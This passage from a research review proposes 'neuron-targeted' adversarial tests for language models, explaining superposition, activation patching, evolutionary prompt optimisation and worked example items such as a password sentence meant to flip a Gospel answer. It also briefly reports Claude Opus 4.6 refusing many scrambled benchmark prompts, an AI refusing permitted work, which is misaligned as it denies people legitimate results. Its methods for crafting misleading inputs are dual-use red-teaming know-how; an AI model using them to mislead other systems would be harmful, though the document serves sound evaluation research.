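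Irrelevant evidence can also make the first of these networks go wrong without an attacker. With evidence of 0.5 for class 1, 0.8 for class 2 and none for class 3, the network correctly scores class 2 highest. Adding 0.3 for class 3 changes the scores to 0.71, 0.59 and 0.09, so the network outputs class 1 even though class 2 still has the most evidence. The added evidence reversed the order of classes 1 and 2, although class 3 itself scored far below both. Neuron-targeted tests are meant to find this kind of error.

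Real attacks closely matched the theory's predictions. Stevinson and colleagues found attacks with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges an input along the gradient while limiting the total change. They compared these with the predicted attacks by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored about 0. Search methods that don't calculate gradients also moved toward the predicted attack, but matched it less closely. In the largest setting, one scored 0.79 and another 0.55. Rewriting questions by trial and error is more like these methods than like projected gradient descent.

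Several controls suggest that the overlaps caused the attacks to succeed. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. When the researchers forced one class vector to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs. To separate the effect of crowding from that of network size, they also compared networks with two and five dimensions at the same ratios of classes to dimensions. The larger network was more accurate under attack, but crowding reduced accuracy in both. It fell from 75.8% with four classes to 11.1% with eight in the two-dimensional network, and from 87.2% to 33.5% in the five-dimensional one.

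### Why some attacks transfer

An attack on one network often works on another trained separately. Stevinson and colleagues offer a reason in their second proposition. If the class vectors and input directions of one network are a rotated copy of another's, both networks have the same overlaps and the same best attack.

They tested this by changing which kinds of evidence appeared together in the training data. When the evidence was independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When classes came in pairs that tended to be active together, 33% of attacks transferred. When each class often appeared with a fixed set of neighbours, the networks settled on nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

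Language models learn from much the same text, so some of the overlaps between their features may be similar, and a question that exploits one could cause errors in several models. But the toy networks shared an architecture and training task, and the researchers had imposed the correlations, so their results may not carry over to language models. A tester would still have to try the question on each model.

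### What changes in image classifiers

Researchers know the features in a toy network because they chose them, but they have to estimate the features in a real network, so the evidence is less direct.

Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different sizes. For the same number of active features, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition, since fewer features are easier to disentangle. They also found that a strong attack activated about 2.8 times as many SAE features in the last stage of the network as a clean image did, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many overlapping features.

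But SAE error is only a proxy for superposition. Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of another change that would lower it, but they haven't ruled one out. Adversarial training could make activations simpler or less noisy without much affecting overlap. A different proxy gives mixed results. According to Shi and colleagues, Bereska and colleagues (2025) measured the effective number of features by how evenly activity is spread over SAE features. As networks became more robust, this number rose on simple tasks when the network had spare capacity, and fell on hard tasks or in networks with little capacity.

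Stevinson and colleagues avoided SAEs by looking only at the final layer, where the class vectors can be read directly from the weights. They trained vision transformers, which classify images, and inserted a narrow layer just before the classes. For each successful attack, they tested whether overlaps between the class vectors predicted the attack's effect on classes other than the correct one and the target. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also suppressed "horse" and boosted "ship". On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the correlation between prediction and effect was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions. It fell to 0.16 with ten dimensions, one for each class.

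Widening the last layer from two dimensions to ten raised accuracy on clean images from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues reasonably argue from these results that vulnerability isn't just a side effect of low capacity. The results also suggest that overlap in the last layer wasn't the main cause, because reducing it barely improved robustness. The attacks exploited either overlaps in earlier layers, which this experiment didn't measure, or something else.

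Another well-known explanation for adversarial examples, from Ilyas and colleagues (2019), is that networks rely on patterns that really do predict the right answer in the training data but are easy to disturb. This explanation places the weakness in the pattern itself. For Stevinson and colleagues, the same pattern can be robust or fragile depending on whether its direction overlaps with the ones that decide the answer. The two explanations can both be true, and Elimadi tries to connect them through experiments. The researchers differ mostly on how much superposition explains. Gorton and Lewis think it may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, whereas Stevinson and colleagues claim only that it is sufficient but not necessary to produce them. The second position fits the evidence better, so a tester who finds that a model is easily misled can't infer that shared representation is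 responsible.

### From pixels to sentences

The attacks on toy networks and image classifiers spread small changes over many input numbers, but a tester can't change words by such small amounts. To activate eight unrelated features, the tester might have to mention eight unrelated things, and a model could fail on such a rambling question for reasons other than shared representation.

An image attack must be too small for people to notice, but an irrelevant sentence in a text test can be conspicuous as long as it doesn't change the correct answer. Tests on language models will therefore probably have to rely on one or two large overlaps rather than many small ones.

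Language models also seem to absorb a good deal of disturbance. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) pushed the running state of six models in chosen directions near the start of the network and measured how much the state changed near the end. The pushes had little effect until their size passed a threshold. Theory predicts something like this, because a network that computes with overlapping features has to keep removing interference while still responding to real features.

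To test for that selectivity, the researchers compared pushes along one likely feature, such as wealth or gender, with pushes along a mixture of two. They summarized the result with an exponent $p$. If $p$ is 2, a mixture crosses the threshold at the same size as a single feature, after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each. If $p$ is higher, the mixture has to be larger than the single feature to cross it. Random directions gave a $p$ of about 2.0, and the likely features had a median of 2.3.

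The difference was consistent across models but small. With $p$ at 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs to be only about 5% larger than a push along one of them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect a higher exponent for the model's true features, since the directions they used are only estimates, and they measured 3 to 3.4 in a toy network with known features. Even exponents in that range would raise the extra size to only 12% to 15%. They also accept that the thresholds may reflect some general stability unrelated to correcting interference.

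For a tester, the threshold probably matters more than the exponent, because it means an irrelevant concept can measurably disturb an early layer without changing the answer. However, the experiment didn't use questions with right and wrong answers, so it can't show how much disturbance is enough to change the answer when a model already gives two answers similar probabilities.

Lu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from ordinary text. For two-step questions like the one about the author of *1984*, they used the angle between the model's internal states on the two separate steps to measure how much those states overlap. They kept only questions for which the model could answer each step separately. In Llama-3.2-3B, groups of questions with more overlap had lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.855. The same measure predicted which facts a model would fail to recall in another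 language, except for Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B.

These are real errors on readable questions, which none of the image studies include. But the correlation is between groups of questions, and averaging within groups usually makes a relationship look stronger than it is for single questions. The researchers also did not change the overlap to see whether the answers improved. Two steps with similar internal states may be alike in other ways that make them hard to combine. In small networks trained on artificial commands, Lu and colleagues checked some alternative explanations, including the length of the command and how often its parts had appeared together in training, and found the same pattern.

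### From overlapping directions to a single neuron

These experiments concern directions in a network's hidden space, and none isolates a polysemantic neuron. The difference matters because rotating that space changes which features each coordinate mixes but leaves the best attack unchanged, according to the second proposition of Stevinson and colleagues.

Each neuron inside an MLP is a unit of the computation because ReLU or Swish acts on it separately. Rotating the neurons would therefore change what the network computes.

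The effect on an answer follows from the same arithmetic as Proposition 1. Let $u_R$ and $u_W$ be the vectors that the model uses to score the right answer and a particular wrong one. A neuron with activation $n$ directly changes the wrong answer's score, relative to the right one's, by

$$n\; w_{\text{out}} \cdot (u_W - u_R)$$

Suppose an irrelevant concept gives the neuron an activation of 2.4, and each unit of activation raises the wrong answer's score by 0.5 relative to the right answer's. The wrong answer gains 1.2. That is enough to make the model answer incorrectly if the right answer was ahead by 1, but not if it was ahead by 3. A neuron that promotes both answers equally has no effect on which one wins, however strongly it fires. A tester therefore needs a question where the neuron affects the right and wrong answers differently and the right answer's lead is small.

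The formula covers only the direct route from the neuron to the answer. Later layers can amplify or cancel the push, and models also rescale the running state before they read from it. The formula still shows how a shared neuron differs from the eight small overlaps. With a shared neuron, one concept is enough to deliver the whole push, so the error is much easier to trigger with a sentence. It is also easier to trigger by accident, so training has had more chances to correct it.

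Elhage and colleagues found one neuron correcting another's interference in a toy network that had to calculate the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. The first neuron handled two features, A and B, unequally. It took in A with weight 2 and B with weight −½, then passed its activation on to A's output with weight ½ and to B's with weight 2. If A is 1 and B is absent, the activation is 2, so A's output is correctly 1 but B's is 4 when it should be 0. If B is −1 and A is absent, the activation is ½, so B's output is correctly 1 and A's is off by only ¼. A second neuron corrected the larger error by strongly suppressing B's output when A would have raised it, and the final ReLU turned the negative result into 0.

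The repair works as long as A and B do not occur together. Suppose the second neuron subtracts 5 from B's output whenever A is 1. If A is 1 and B is −1, the shared neuron's activation is 2½ and it sends 5 to B's output, which the second neuron cancels. The network then outputs 0 for B, as if B were absent, when the correct output is 1. Testing one feature at a time would not reveal this error.

Language models have circuits that tell a neuron's meanings apart, and these may fail in the same way when two meanings occur together. If they do, the neuron that suppresses the right answer could be a different one with a single clear meaning, so a tester would have to examine both neurons. Switching off only the polysemantic neuron would not be enough to explain the error.

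Kong and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues review, came closest to testing neuron sharing directly. They split each neuron in small networks into several sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. On logic tasks, this made the neurons less polysemantic and the networks more accurate, with the largest gains where neurons had been handling the most features. This is consistent with sharing causing errors. But splitting neurons at random worked nearly as well as splitting them carefully, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from separating the particular features that collided. Another limitation is that the experiment measured accuracy on ordinary inputs, not on questions written to make two features collide.

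## How to build a neuron-targeted test

Researchers have already done most of the work needed to write a neuron-targeted test question, though separately and for other purposes. They have described what makes neurons fire, searched for text that fires them, and identified neurons that change a model's answer. A procedure that combines these steps is still only a proposal, but the idea of using descriptions of neurons to write misleading inputs goes back to at least 2020.

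### Misleading inputs from explanations

In 2020, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas published *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. For each neuron, they searched for the logical combination of simple concepts, such as "water or river, but not blue", that best matched the inputs that activated it. They did this for an image classifier and for a small language model that classified whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither.

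Many neurons in the language model followed crude rules. One fired when the second sentence mentioned a couch. In one example, the first sentence described women doing crafts around a table, and the second said the women were sitting around a table. The model correctly answered that the second followed from the first. Mu and Andreas then added to the second sentence that the table was near a couch. The correct answer became "neither", because the first sentence doesn't mention a couch, but the model answered "contradiction".

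The couch example is evidence that a description of a neuron can predict an error and its direction. It is not a full neuron-targeted test, because the added words changed the correct answer and the neuron had one crude function rather than two unrelated ones.

In *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jorge García-Carrasco, Alejandro Maté and Juan Trujillo study how GPT-2 Small completes three-letter acronyms, such as "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer". They isolated the part of the network responsible for the task, used a search to find inputs on which it failed, and traced the failures to particular components. However, the circuit for this task consists mainly of attention heads, and every word of the phrase matters to the answer, so the inputs contained no irrelevant text.

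Other researchers made both halves of the approach more general. Also in 2024, a search method called evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO) produced fairly readable text for any chosen neuron. By November 2026, Tigges and colleagues were using software agents to write the descriptions, and a neuron's description was enough to write text that activated it.

### The procedure

1. Choose a neuron that can change the answer to some question.
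2. Group the texts that activate the neuron by concept.
3. Check what the neuron writes in each group.
4. Find a short text from a group that has nothing to do with the question.
5. Add the text to the question without changing the correct answer.
6. Measure the neuron's activation, above all at the token where the model gives its answer.
7. Ask someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test to answer the question.
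8. Write the matched control.

If the added text doesn't activate the neuron, the tester has to find another text, and if no text works, another neuron.

### Choosing a neuron that affects the answer

Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, measure a neuron's effect with activation patching. They run the model on one prompt, store the neuron's activation, and substitute it while the model works on another prompt. Let $r$ be the right answer to the prompt the model is working on, and $r'$ the answer to the prompt that supplied the activation. The neuron's effect is

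$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r') - P(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r) - P^*(r)}{P^*(r)}\right]$$

where $P$ is a probability before the substitution and $P^*$ the same probability after it. Suppose the substitution lowers the right answer from 80% to 40% and raises the other from 1% to 2%. Both fractions equal 1, so the effect is 1. The neuron has clearly done something, yet the model still gives the right answer, which is now ahead by 40% to 2%. The formula is good for ranking neurons, but a tester must also look at how far ahead the right answer is.

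Patching can also rule out unpromising candidates with little compute. The tester takes the neuron's strongest activation on the irrelevant topic and substitutes it while the model processes the plain question. If the model still answers correctly, a sentence on that topic is unlikely to cause an error through this neuron. This check will probably rule out most candidates, since changing which fact the model recalls usually takes many neurons.

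The choice of question matters as much as the choice of neuron, because a neuron can more easily reverse the order of two answers when their scores are close. A model converts scores into probabilities, and the difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the right answer has a probability of 60% and the wrong one 30%, the right answer leads by ln 2, or about 0.7. At 90% against 3%, it leads by about 3.4, so a neuron would have to change the score difference by almost five times as much to reverse the order. A tester can run a few hundred plain questions and keep those where the right answer has a small lead.

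Descriptions help narrow down which units to test, but they are weak evidence about which units affect an answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features, found by a relative of the sparse autoencoder, that both fire on the word "green" and promote green-related words. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

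The features had different effects because they fed into different later features. The one that had had no effect fed into features about hexadecimal colour codes, the strings of digits and letters that web pages use for colours. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing that feature did change the answer, from the code for green to the code for blue.

Anthropic then tried this on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the model's answer when suppressed. The Claude model Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely suppressing them was to change the answer. The score runs from 0, if the right feature always came first, to 1, if it always came last, and guessing would average 0.5. With only the texts that most strongly activated each feature, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than chance. A list of the words each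 feature promotes improved the score to 0.446. Information about later features helped more, and with all three kinds of information Opus scored 0.355.

This experiment was preliminary and tested features, but the researchers expect the approach to work for any component with a vector in the residual stream. Even the best score leaves a lot of uncertainty. A tester can use descriptions and connections to make a shortlist, but should use patching to choose from it.

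To shortlist neurons, Shone and Dunlap combine the passages that activate each neuron most, an automatic description of the neuron and a readout of its output. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chooses the neurons. Neurons chosen this way generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

They looked for neurons that match a topic well, but a tester wants a mismatch. A tester could start with the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keep those that promote a plausible wrong answer to some question, then look among them for neurons that fire on a topic far from that question.

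### Grouping the triggers and reading the output

A single description of a neuron often hides the second meaning the tester is looking for. *NeuronScope* criticises earlier methods for forcing one description onto each neuron, which leads to vague generalisations, and for not using the neuron's activations to refine it step by step.

The opposite mistake is to split one meaning into several, as happened with Cammarata's Titanic neuron. Grouping by circuit, as Tigges and colleagues do, makes this mistake less likely. If the same earlier neurons drive the firing on two topics, the network probably treats the topics as related, and text about one may affect answers about the other for that reason rather than because the neuron is polysemantic.

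A tester then has to find out what the neuron adds to the model for each group. Its output vector is always the same, but a gated neuron can add either that vector or its reverse. If a neuron has positive activations on sailing and negative ones on subtraction, it pushes the model in opposite directions on the two topics, and a tester who overlooked the sign would predict the wrong error.

The J-lens is one tool for reading the output. According to *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space* (Makwana, 2026), it decodes what a model is most likely about to say from the model's internal state. Makwana ran the lens in reverse on the small model Qwen3-1.7B, using a few words to derive a vector that pushes the model toward a behaviour. This worked very well for simple behaviours, such as writing in capitals, but was brittle for complex ones that a few words can't express.

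The same limit probably applies when a tester reads a neuron's output. A list of words makes it easy to recognise a push toward "John", but a push toward subtracting may not correspond to any word. In that case, the tester would have to set the neuron's activation by hand on a few sums and check how the answers change.

### The search objective

Let $q$ be the question and $s$ the text that the tester adds. The search can then take the form

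$$\max_{s}\;\bigl[\sigma\, n(s,q) - \lambda\, C(s,q)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad A(s,q) = A(q)$$

Here $n(s,q)$ is the target neuron's activation at the token where the model gives its answer. The sign $\sigma$ is +1 if positive activations push toward the wrong answer and −1 if negative ones do. $C(s,q)$ measures how unnatural the whole text is, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The condition on the right requires the correct answer $A$ to stay the same when the tester adds $s$.

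A computer can calculate everything inside the brackets. A person or an independent program has to check the condition, because it concerns the truth rather than the model's output. The search also needs two restrictions that the formula leaves out. The added text must stay on the irrelevant topic, or the search may find text about the relevant one. It also must not contain the wrong answer, since a model may repeat a word it has just read.

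### Evolutionary prompt optimisation

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, built EPO to solve nearly the same problem. Image researchers had long studied neurons by adjusting a picture until the chosen neuron fired as strongly as possible. With text, the same approach produces gibberish unless something holds it back. EPO therefore maximises

$$f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} H\bigl(m(t_{\le i}),\, t_{i+1}\bigr)$$

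where $f(t)$ is the activation caused by the prompt $t$, and $k$ is the number of tokens in it. The second part is the prompt's average cross-entropy. For each token, $H$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model $m$ gave it after reading the tokens before it, so a surprising token adds more than a predictable one. Natural text has a low average.

The right $\lambda$ differs from neuron to neuron, so EPO tries several at once:

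1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens each, and eight values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient to estimate how much every possible change of a single token would raise the score. Keep the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, each with one randomly chosen token changed to one of the promising candidates.
4. Run all 256 copies through the model to get their true scores. For each $\lambda$, keep the copy that scores best, then return to step 2.

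The gradient only suggests candidates. Its estimates can be badly wrong because words change in discrete steps, and step 4 catches the mistakes. The search also tends to get stuck, so every 30 rounds it discards all but one prompt and continues from there. It stops after 300 rounds, which take about 200 seconds on a single graphics processor. The output is a set of prompts ranging from the most natural to the most activating.

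### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues looked most closely at L10.N5, a neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, an older open model. It reacts strongly to phrases that introduce examples. Using EPO, they found "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo", but also misspellings such as "exmaple" and jumbled combinations such as "ie example, if". A tester would be very unlikely to find some of these in ordinary text.

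Two of the prompts show the trade-off between strength and naturalness. "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" gave an activation of 7.34 with a cross-entropy of 3.48. A jumble that ends in "example," gave 10.16 with a cross-entropy of 8.16. The jumble scores higher at $\lambda = 0.1$ (9.34 to 6.99), but the readable prompt scores higher once $\lambda$ passes about 0.6, and at $\lambda = 1$ it leads by 3.86 to 2.00.

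For comparison, 12-token passages of ordinary text have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, and the researchers treat anything below 6 as within the normal range. This limit is generous, since "Jenni Maree, use the percent (so if" scores 4.95 and makes no sense. Cross-entropy measures how predictable each word is from the words before it, so a text can score within the normal range without meaning anything. A tester would have to write a proper sentence using elements of EPO's output, then measure the activation again.

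L10.N5 also shows why maximising the activation can lead a tester to the wrong meaning. Nearly everything that drives this neuron above an activation of 5 has to do with examples, but many other prompts also activate it below 5. An unrestricted search therefore moves toward examples and away from the weaker, unrelated triggers the tester wants. To find those, the tester could start the search from text on the unrelated topic and forbid every word connected with examples.

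EPO can already work with such a ban. When Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that would make the model output "dog", they rejected any prompt that contained those letters, because the search otherwise often repeated the word. It found "canine" instead, and a phrase about animals that can quickly startle "your".

Some neurons don't become clearer at high activations. Even at its strongest, neuron L3.N1000 of the same model responds to an odd mixture that seems to include words for components, such as "nodal" and "subsystem", numbered list items, and "depending". A tester could strongly activate this neuron with text that matches any of its meanings, but it is in an early layer, so many later layers could correct its output.

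Results also vary with the random starting point. Over 60 runs on L10.N5, the highest activation per run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, and the highest with a cross-entropy under 5 ranged from 0 to 8.6. One failed run is therefore little evidence that a neuron can't be strongly activated. Sixty runs at 200 seconds each take three hours and twenty minutes, which is practical for one neuron but not for thousands.

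A tester who wants natural text may do as well searching existing text as running EPO. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens, using random directions in the residual stream as targets. When they accepted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the scan tended to do slightly better. One scan can also serve many neurons, while EPO must be run again for each. But existing text rarely combines the irrelevant topic with the question, so the scan can supply only the added sentence, and the tester still has to measure its effect alongside the question.

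Writing text from a description of the neuron, as Tigges and colleagues did, avoids much of this trouble, because someone who knows what the neuron detects can write a normal sentence on one topic from the start. This method will probably produce most of the usable items, and EPO can help find triggers missing from the description.

### Measuring the activation and checking the item

The simplest place to add text is before the question, where *Signal in the Noise* also puts its snippets. But a neuron works on one token at a time, so if it fires on the added sentence, it writes its vector into the running state of a token in that sentence, and only attention in later layers can carry the effect to the answer. The tester should therefore record the activation at every token and give the most weight to the token where the answer begins.

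Neurons differ in how far back in the prompt their triggers can be. Among the neurons that Thompson and colleagues examined, one in layer 2 depended on the last few tokens, while those in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier words. But *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports that even some first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small depend on the surrounding text, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. If a test item contains "harbour" and its control contains "neighbor", they differ in spelling convention as well as topic, which could affect such a neuron.

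An activation also has to be large relative to the neuron's other activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or, for negative activations, below the 3rd. A reasonable rule would be to accept an item only if it puts the neuron's activation in one of those ranges, and a control only if it keeps the activation well outside both.

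To check that the added text doesn't change the correct answer, the tester should give the question with the added text to some people and the plain question to others, without telling either group what the item is for. If the two groups' answers differ, the item is faulty, however the model responds. A calculator can check the arithmetic, but a person still has to confirm that the words describe the intended sum.

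The matched control should have the same number of tokens as the interfering text, because a longer text moves the question further from the start of the prompt. It should also be equally natural and equally far from the question's topic. Several controls are better than one, since any single sentence may help or hurt the model's performance for unrelated reasons.

### A question about Luke

The following item is an illustration that nobody has run. It targets Shone and Dunlap's John neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which fires on password cracking and on the authorship of the fourth Gospel. The neuron promotes "John" when its activation is negative, so $\sigma$ is −1 and the tester searches for the most negative activation. The tester also has to check that the neuron doesn't promote "Luke" equally, because if it did, it couldn't change which name scores higher.

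The question is "Which Gospel tells the story of Zacchaeus, the tax collector who climbed a tree? Answer with one name." The story appears only in Luke, and a model's answer is probably less certain than its answer about the order of the Gospels. Asking for one name fixes where the answer begins.

The interfering text, "The IT department tested everyone's password with a free cracking program," comes first. It points to John the Ripper without naming it. The control is "The IT department shrank everyone's photos with a free compression program." Both sentences have 11 words, and neither is related to Zacchaeus. The correct answer is Luke in both cases, but the model is predicted to answer John after the password sentence only.

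Suppose that with the control, the model gives Luke 60% and John 30%, so Luke's score is about 0.7 higher, and the neuron's activation is −1. The activation is unlikely to be zero, since a question about the Gospels probably activates the neuron by itself. Suppose also that the password sentence lowers the activation to −3, and that each unit of decrease adds 0.5 to John's score relative to Luke's. John then gains 1.0 and overtakes Luke, by about 52% to 38%.

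These numbers are invented, and the item would more likely fail at the measuring stage. By the time the model answers, it has read a question about a tax collector in a tree, and the neuron may no longer respond to the password program. The network's layers also run from 0 to 31, so only the three layers after layer 28 could carry an effect from the added sentence to the answer.

A revised item could refer to both topics through to the end: "An IT trainer sets a practice password for her cracking program. It is the name of the only Gospel that mentions Zacchaeus. What is the password?" The control replaces the password with a file name and the cracking program with a compression program. The answer to both is still Luke. A careful checker would reject a version ending with "What name appears on the screen?", because the program could be John the Ripper and display its own name, which would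 make "John" a defensible answer.

Even a clean result would not prove that the neuron is responsible, because other neurons may also promote "John" after text about password cracking. Confirming the neuron's role would require intervening on it directly.

### A question in arithmetic

Language models seem to do simple sums partly with a "bag of heuristics", as Nikankin and colleagues called it in 2024. Each heuristic neuron detects a pattern in the numbers being added or in their sum, and promotes answers that fit. For 120 + 16, some neurons promote numbers that end in 6, others promote numbers with a 3 in the tens place, and together they single out 136.

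Du and colleagues looked for such neurons in Llama3-8B by patching every neuron in layers 16 to 31, one at a time, and kept the 320 with the largest average effect. Setting all 320 to zero reduced accuracy on additions from 92.0% to 0.3%, but accuracy was 92.1% when they zeroed 320 random neurons instead.

The researchers then made the model give wrong answers of their choice. To turn 136 into 137, they set the 50 most important neurons for results ending in 6 to zero. They also set the 50 most important neurons for results ending in 7 to their average values for such results. Across all pairs of final digits, this worked for 81.4% of problems. Because the theory predicts the exact wrong answer, a tester can distinguish the expected failure, 137, from other errors, such as 126.

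A test could start from a neuron that takes part in more than one heuristic. For example, a neuron that promotes results ending in 7 might fire both on sums with such a result and on sums whose first number is between 110 and 130. It would fire on 120 + 16 only because 120 is in that range, and would push the model toward 137 instead of 136. The numbers themselves cause the interference, so the test doesn't need interfering text. A good control is 102 + 34, which has the same answer and also needs no carrying, but starts with a number outside the range.

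To build a word problem, the tester would run ordinary text without numbers through the model and look for topics that activate the 320 neurons. If the neuron for results ending in 7 also fired on chess, the item could be "A chess club has 120 members, and 16 more join. How many members does it have?" The control would replace the chess club with a choir. Nobody has reported such a neuron. Du and colleagues found that silencing the neurons for one digit slightly lowered accuracy on sums with other digits. They suspect superposition, but this concerns neurons shared within arithmetic rather than with topics like chess.

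The added words should contain no other numbers. A mention of platform 7 might well activate a neuron for 7, but if the model then answered 137, it could have copied the 7 from the text.

Changing the model's answer required altering up to 100 neurons at once. Targeting one neuron will therefore rarely be enough, and a tester would need sums that the model only just gets right. Aiming for a nearby digit would also help. Changing a final 0 to a 2 succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with only 29.9% for changing it to a 4.

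Selecting these neurons by their strongest triggers works badly. When Du and colleagues tried to classify the 320 neurons from the prompts that activated them most, they could assign only 66 to any of their patterns. A simple classifier that used all 320 activations together worked better, identifying each digit of the result with more than 90% accuracy. Its weights showed which neurons mattered for which digit. They tested bare sums with results below 1,000, and each result is a single token in this model. Before using a word problem, the tester would therefore have to repeat the patching to see whether the same neurons still produce the answer.

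## How these tests differ from other adversarial tests

An ordinary adversarial question succeeds if the model gets it wrong and the right answer isn't in doubt. The author of a neuron-targeted question takes on more, because they also say why the model will fail and then have to show it. Alongside the question and its answer, they supply a matched control, a named neuron and a predicted wrong answer, and they make three claims:

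1. The model fails more often with the interfering text than with the control.
2. The interfering text activates the neuron and the control does not.
3. The extra failures go away when the tester keeps the neuron at the value it has with the control.

The first two could both be true by coincidence, since the interfering text also changes the activations of thousands of other neurons. The tester can test the explanation only by keeping the neuron at its usual value. A neuron-targeted test can therefore go wrong even when the model gives the wrong answer the tester predicted, if it does so for some other reason.

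### Changing the numbers, or a single word

The maths problems in *Adversarial Math Word Problem Generation* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) are a good example of a test that comes without an explanation. The researchers wanted to write homework that students could do and chatbots couldn't, so they changed the numbers in school problems and left the words alone. They had GPT-4 turn each problem into a short program, varied the numbers in it and discarded variants with odd intermediate results, such as a negative number of apples. In the strictest version, the new numbers were also similar in size to the old ones and no harder to calculate with.

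They generated 100 variants of each problem and counted the problem as failed if the model got any of them wrong. By this measure, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, a standard collection of school word problems, fell from 91% to 52%, though on average it got only 6.9% of the variants wrong. Under the same rule, a model with a random 1% chance of error on each variant would fail 63% of the problems. Counting the worst case makes sense if an attacker needs only one weakness, but it mixes random errors with failures that have a cause worth finding.

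Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, add that when a test changes the numbers in a problem, nobody can tell whether the model's reasoning or its arithmetic failed. They kept the numbers and scrambled the text of competition problems in 13 reversible ways, such as spelling every word backwards, and told the model how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still did well, while open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, and the benchmark counts refusals as mistakes because it scores only correct final answers. Neuron-targeted tests require access to a model's internals, so most testers will have to use open models, which also have more failures to find.

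Changing a single word in a question can make a model fail, as Sun, Dai and Ye (2026) show in *MSCR*. For each word, their program collects possible replacements from the nearest words in the model's own embedding space, the dictionary WordNet, and a second language model that fills in the blank. It tries them one after another and stops at the first wrong answer. A stronger model then checks that the answer is wrong for the altered question. In one example, changing "Josh" to "he" made Llama-3-70B fail.

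The twelve open models lost between 18.8 and 49.9 percentage points on GSM8K, and between 12.6 and 35.4 on the harder MATH500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had the largest drop on GSM8K, from 85.9% to 36.0%.

Some of that loss probably comes from chance rather than the replaced words. The models generated their answers with some randomness, so they would sometimes fail an unchanged question too, and a program that stops at the first error counts these chance failures. If a model has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt, it has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 30 attempts. A fair control would ask the unchanged question just as many times.

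The results for two commercial models avoid this problem. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o were tested only on finished questions that the program had written against Gemma 3 27B, and their GSM8K scores fell by 15.9 and 17.2 points. But *MSCR* allows antonyms among its initial candidates, which can change a question's meaning and make a correct answer look wrong. The checking model should catch such cases, as long as it can solve the altered question.

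Turning the "Josh" question into a neuron-targeted test would require finding a neuron whose activation changes with the pronoun, predicting the wrong answer from the neuron's output, and showing that restoring the activation restores the right answer. The word search finds a failure but does none of these steps.

### Looking for the failure inside the model

Some researchers do look inside the network to trace a failure. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed either the characters' names (341 problems) or the format of the numbers (336) in 677 GSM8K problems, for example by writing "5 dollars" for "$5". They generated answers without randomness and counted a "flip" when a model solved the original but failed the variant.

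| Model | All changes | Names | Number formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These rates count only changes from right to wrong. A model near its limit will also sometimes go from wrong to right, so its accuracy falls by less than its flip rate. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), an earlier benchmark by Mirzadeh and colleagues, also found that models are steadier when names change than when numbers do, but it changed the numbers' values, not just their format.

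Han and colleagues used activation patching to find where the flips arose, testing 60 flips per model. They ran the model on the variant and replaced its running state at the differing tokens, one layer at a time, with the state from the original question. This restored the right answer in 43 of 60 cases for Llama, 3 for Mistral and none for Qwen. They concluded that Llama's failures pass through a bottleneck, while the other two models' failures spread through redundant pathways.

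The zero for Qwen is puzzling because replacing the state at every differing token in the first layer should nearly recreate the original run, in which the model was right. The reason may be technical. For example, the two prompts don't line up if "5 dollars" and "$5" have different numbers of tokens.

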